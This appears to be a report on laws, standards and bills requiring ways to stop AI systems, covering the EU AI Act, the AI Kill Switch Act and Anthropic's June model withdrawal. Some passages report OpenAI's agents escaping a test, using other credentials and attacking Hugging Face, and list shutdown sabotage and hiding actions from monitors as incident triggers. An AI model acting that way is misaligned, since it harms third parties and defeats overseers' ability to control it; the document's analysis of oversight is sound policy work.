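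A company can stop its own agent even if it can't halt every copy of the model behind it. The invoice company, for example, can cut off its payment agent's access to the bank and test the cutoff every month. This would fail against an agent that could obtain other credentials and continue on somebody else's machines, as OpenAI's agents did for a time in July. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. But cutting off bank access is enough to deal with an altered invoice or a faulty update, and the company can have that switch working before its agents make their first payment.

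## What laws and standards require

Few laws require a company to have a working way to stop its automated systems. Such a law has to specify who must be able to stop a system, who may order a stop, what evidence the order requires, and what happens afterwards. The European Union has gone further than most on who must be able to stop a system, while American proposals concentrate on who may order a stop.

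### The "stop" button in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers "high-risk" systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

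These duties cover information, authority and means, but the Act sets no time limit for a stop. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a court might well expect people to be able to stop a fast system quickly. The EU's trading rules are more specific and set a five-second limit for alerts.

Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although some police and migration uses can be exempt.

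The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 would probably not require a stop button in the invoice chain, although the company that lost €48,000 would have had good reason to install one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws that apply to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment is high-risk if it assesses a person's creditworthiness, but ordinary invoice processing mainly raises questions of data protection.

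The deployer of a high-risk system must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the deployer decides whether the condition is met. The deployer also depends on the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model.

National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling it, but no public authority can stop the system directly. An authority can give the company up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, a chain running continuously at 600 actions an hour would take about 300,000 actions.

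### A rule for one system, a chain from several firms

Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to a single "high-risk AI system". Suppose a company ranks job applicants with one firm's agent, which runs on a second firm's model, and sends rejections with a third firm's email agent. A recruiter notices that the ranking agent rejects everyone with a foreign degree and presses that agent's stop button. The ranking stops, but the email agent keeps sending the rejections already in its queue.

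Whether the button meets Article 14 may depend on whether the email agent belongs to the same system. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act does not define an agent, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents. They think the omission is deliberate, because the Act regulates what systems do rather than how engineers build them, and they have no doubt that it covers agents. Applying it is harder because the model and the agent built on it are regulated separately, and their providers may be different companies with different duties.

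Those duties can also pass to another company, since one that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider. The original provider must still supply information and reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act requires this help for showing that the system complies, not for stopping it. The new provider, now responsible for the stop, may then have less control over the system than the company still running the model.

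The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on technical access and assistance, but not on how to stop their systems together. In the recruitment example, a useful contract would require the email firm to freeze its queue within a minute of a valid request and confirm that it had.

Without such a contract, a company has to rely on goodwill. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names had to work together to contain it. One participant later said that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

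### Human judgment over weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although it is sometimes described as doing so. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, which may then select and attack individual targets by itself.

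The directive doesn't fix what level is appropriate. This lets the armed forces treat a missile defence system differently from a drone that searches for vehicles, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge compliance. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, although their operators have the least time to step in.

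The directive is more specific than the AI Act about stopping. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further instructions. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets by itself. By contrast, the Patriot software in 2003 counted a missing reply as a sign of attack.

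### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven.

| Law | What has to stop | Who acts or gives the order | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, or the supply of a system or model | The deployer or provider; authorities can restrict supply | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a breach of the rules |
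| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation | The head of any central government agency can require it | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A service that breaks safety duties | The science minister | A breach found by an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | A system in operation | The developer and provider; authorities can also require it | A serious incident |
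| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or the whole service | The provider; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | A service | The provider; regulators can also order it | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system | The provider, within 96 hours of learning of the change | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI content |

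Only the EU, Vietnam and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The Korean law has the clearest emergency trigger, but it lets the head of any central agency request a stop and puts nobody in charge. In an emergency, two agencies could send conflicting requests, or each could wait for the other.

Seven out of forty somewhat understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots. If they counted as one entry, the total would be seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards, company policies or voluntary commitments, which mostly aren't legally binding. Perez also leaves out laws about older activities that now use AI, so the count excludes state rules on self-driving cars and the trading rules that require brokers to block bad orders. A company in a regulated industry may have a strict duty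 to stop that doesn't appear in his review.

His finding about what happens after a stop is harder to dismiss, because none of the laws in force sets out the order in which to halt the parts of an agent system, or who may approve a restart. China's 2026 measures do require providers to keep the records when they stop a service over a major security threat.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None of the laws he reviewed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

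American states have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority power to interrupt the model.

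The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies, under various conditions, to delay development or withhold a model from release, but Perez found no commitment in them to halt a model already in use. The companies can still halt a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### Standards for a stop

Technical standards could turn a phrase like "safe state" into something an engineer can test. Machinery already has such a standard, IEC 60204-1, which distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

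A payment chain could use similar categories. For category 0, the company would cut the connection to the bank immediately. For category 1, it would let a half-sent order finish before cutting the connection. For category 2, it would block new payments but keep the connection open so the treasurer could still send cancellations. Category 2 would suit the altered invoice best.

Standards for AI have not reached this level of detail. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European draft on human oversight was still a working document in early 2026, and the standards bodies hoped to finish the full set of standards in the last quarter of the year. The Future Society, a research group, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in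 ways nobody can trace.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It recommends having mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 includes guidance on returning to an earlier version and turning features off. Neither document prescribes a drill to show that a whole chain has stopped.

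Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that these would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

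Congressman Josh Gottheimer's bill on rogue AI agents deals mainly with information, despite its title. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) claims that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. The claim comes from a sponsor and cites no figure, but a company can't switch off an agent it doesn't know about. For an ordinary business, an accurate list of agents and their credentials may be more useful than an off switch controlled by the model's developer.

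### An order about some users that stopped everyone

The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows what can happen when a government orders a stop without a law designed for it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies had access to Mythos 5 itself.

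The Commerce Department issued its order three days later. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An Axios headline that Perez cites gives the company's deadline as 90 minutes.

The government used export controls, which normally limit what foreigners can obtain. It never published the order. It cited a demonstrated way around Fable 5's filters but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

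Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages over 19 days. The restart was more careful than OpenAI's in the same summer because Anthropic fixed the demonstrated weakness first. It is unclear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, because people still disagree about how dangerous the weakness was.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system.

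These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

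Before using the power, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include an AI sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, losses would reach $100 million in about ten minutes, probably before the three officials had finished consulting. The power is better suited to a danger that lasts for days. Other triggers could apply before anyone is hurt, but the trigger for unintended goals is very broad. Its literal wording might cover an agent that books a hotel its user didn't want, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

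The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that this exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could plausibly rely on that phrase.

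The bill covers what happens after a system is stopped in more detail than the laws in force do. A company that received an order would have to preserve records of the system's operation and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on). It would also have to notify users where practical and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force during the review, and the request would fail if no decision came within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. But the bill doesn't set an expiry date for an order or the conditions for a restart.

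A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company at the $500 million threshold, 25 days of the maximum fine for defying an order would equal a year's revenue from the system.

Supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which interprets the duty as covering AI agents as well as models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argues that recent attacks by agents make the bill urgent. But the bill wouldn't reach every copy of a model, because it appears not to cover companies that only publish a model for others to download and don't sell access through their own service.

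### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that one senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

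The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Officials could act before an incident happened, but they would have to rely on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong and harder for a court to review.

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early October 2026, and the House had left for a break until after the November elections.

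Two California bills also failed. One, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control. They would have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have extended the shutdown duty to some operators of large computing clusters. Perez found no law in force that does this.

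Under the PAUSE Act of 2026, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying if a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, and could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This rule combines a circuit breaker with an approval step. The stop can also do harm, since a person in distress might lose the conversation while waiting for the moderator.

### Whether stops should be mandatory

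A company bears only part of the damage when its system harms outsiders, so it may spend too little on being able to stop the system. Knight Capital had a strong financial reason to install an automatic limit but hadn't done so. An AI developer whose agents attack another company may have less to lose than Knight did. A legal duty could also help staff who want to interrupt a profitable service and would otherwise have to justify the cost to a superior.

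Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His first point is persuasive for fast attacks. Hugging Face cut off the intruders itself, and no federal order could have reached OpenAI before anyone knew whose agents they were. His second point depends on what the law requires, because passing regular drills would be harder to treat as a formality than owning a switch that is never used.

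Disruption is a serious concern because one model can serve many unrelated businesses. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a hospital that only used such software wouldn't have to, but it could lose the software if the government stopped the underlying model. The bill would require the Secretary to consider graduated measures, including switching to a backup system or an earlier version. These would help only if the hospital had already tested the backup.

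Thierer thinks the power is more likely to be misused, or to cause unforeseen problems, than to stop an emergency. A government could exaggerate a danger to punish a company it disliked. But the June order shows that governments can order stops without such a law. Officials published no reasons and had set no trigger in advance, and a demonstrated way around a filter would probably not count as a covered incident under the bill. A statute could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them, although a ready-made power might tempt them to use it more often.

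Perez proposes limits that would reduce this risk. Officials issuing an emergency order would have to give their reasons, specify which activity must stop, spare other users as far as possible and state the conditions for a restart. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary.

Cost is a weaker objection to a basic switch at the largest developers, since Anthropic could already withdraw a model from everyone. Finer controls cost more because a provider has to know enough about its users to stop some without stopping the rest. Collecting that information also reduces users' privacy. If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the June order more narrowly, but it would also have held sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong.
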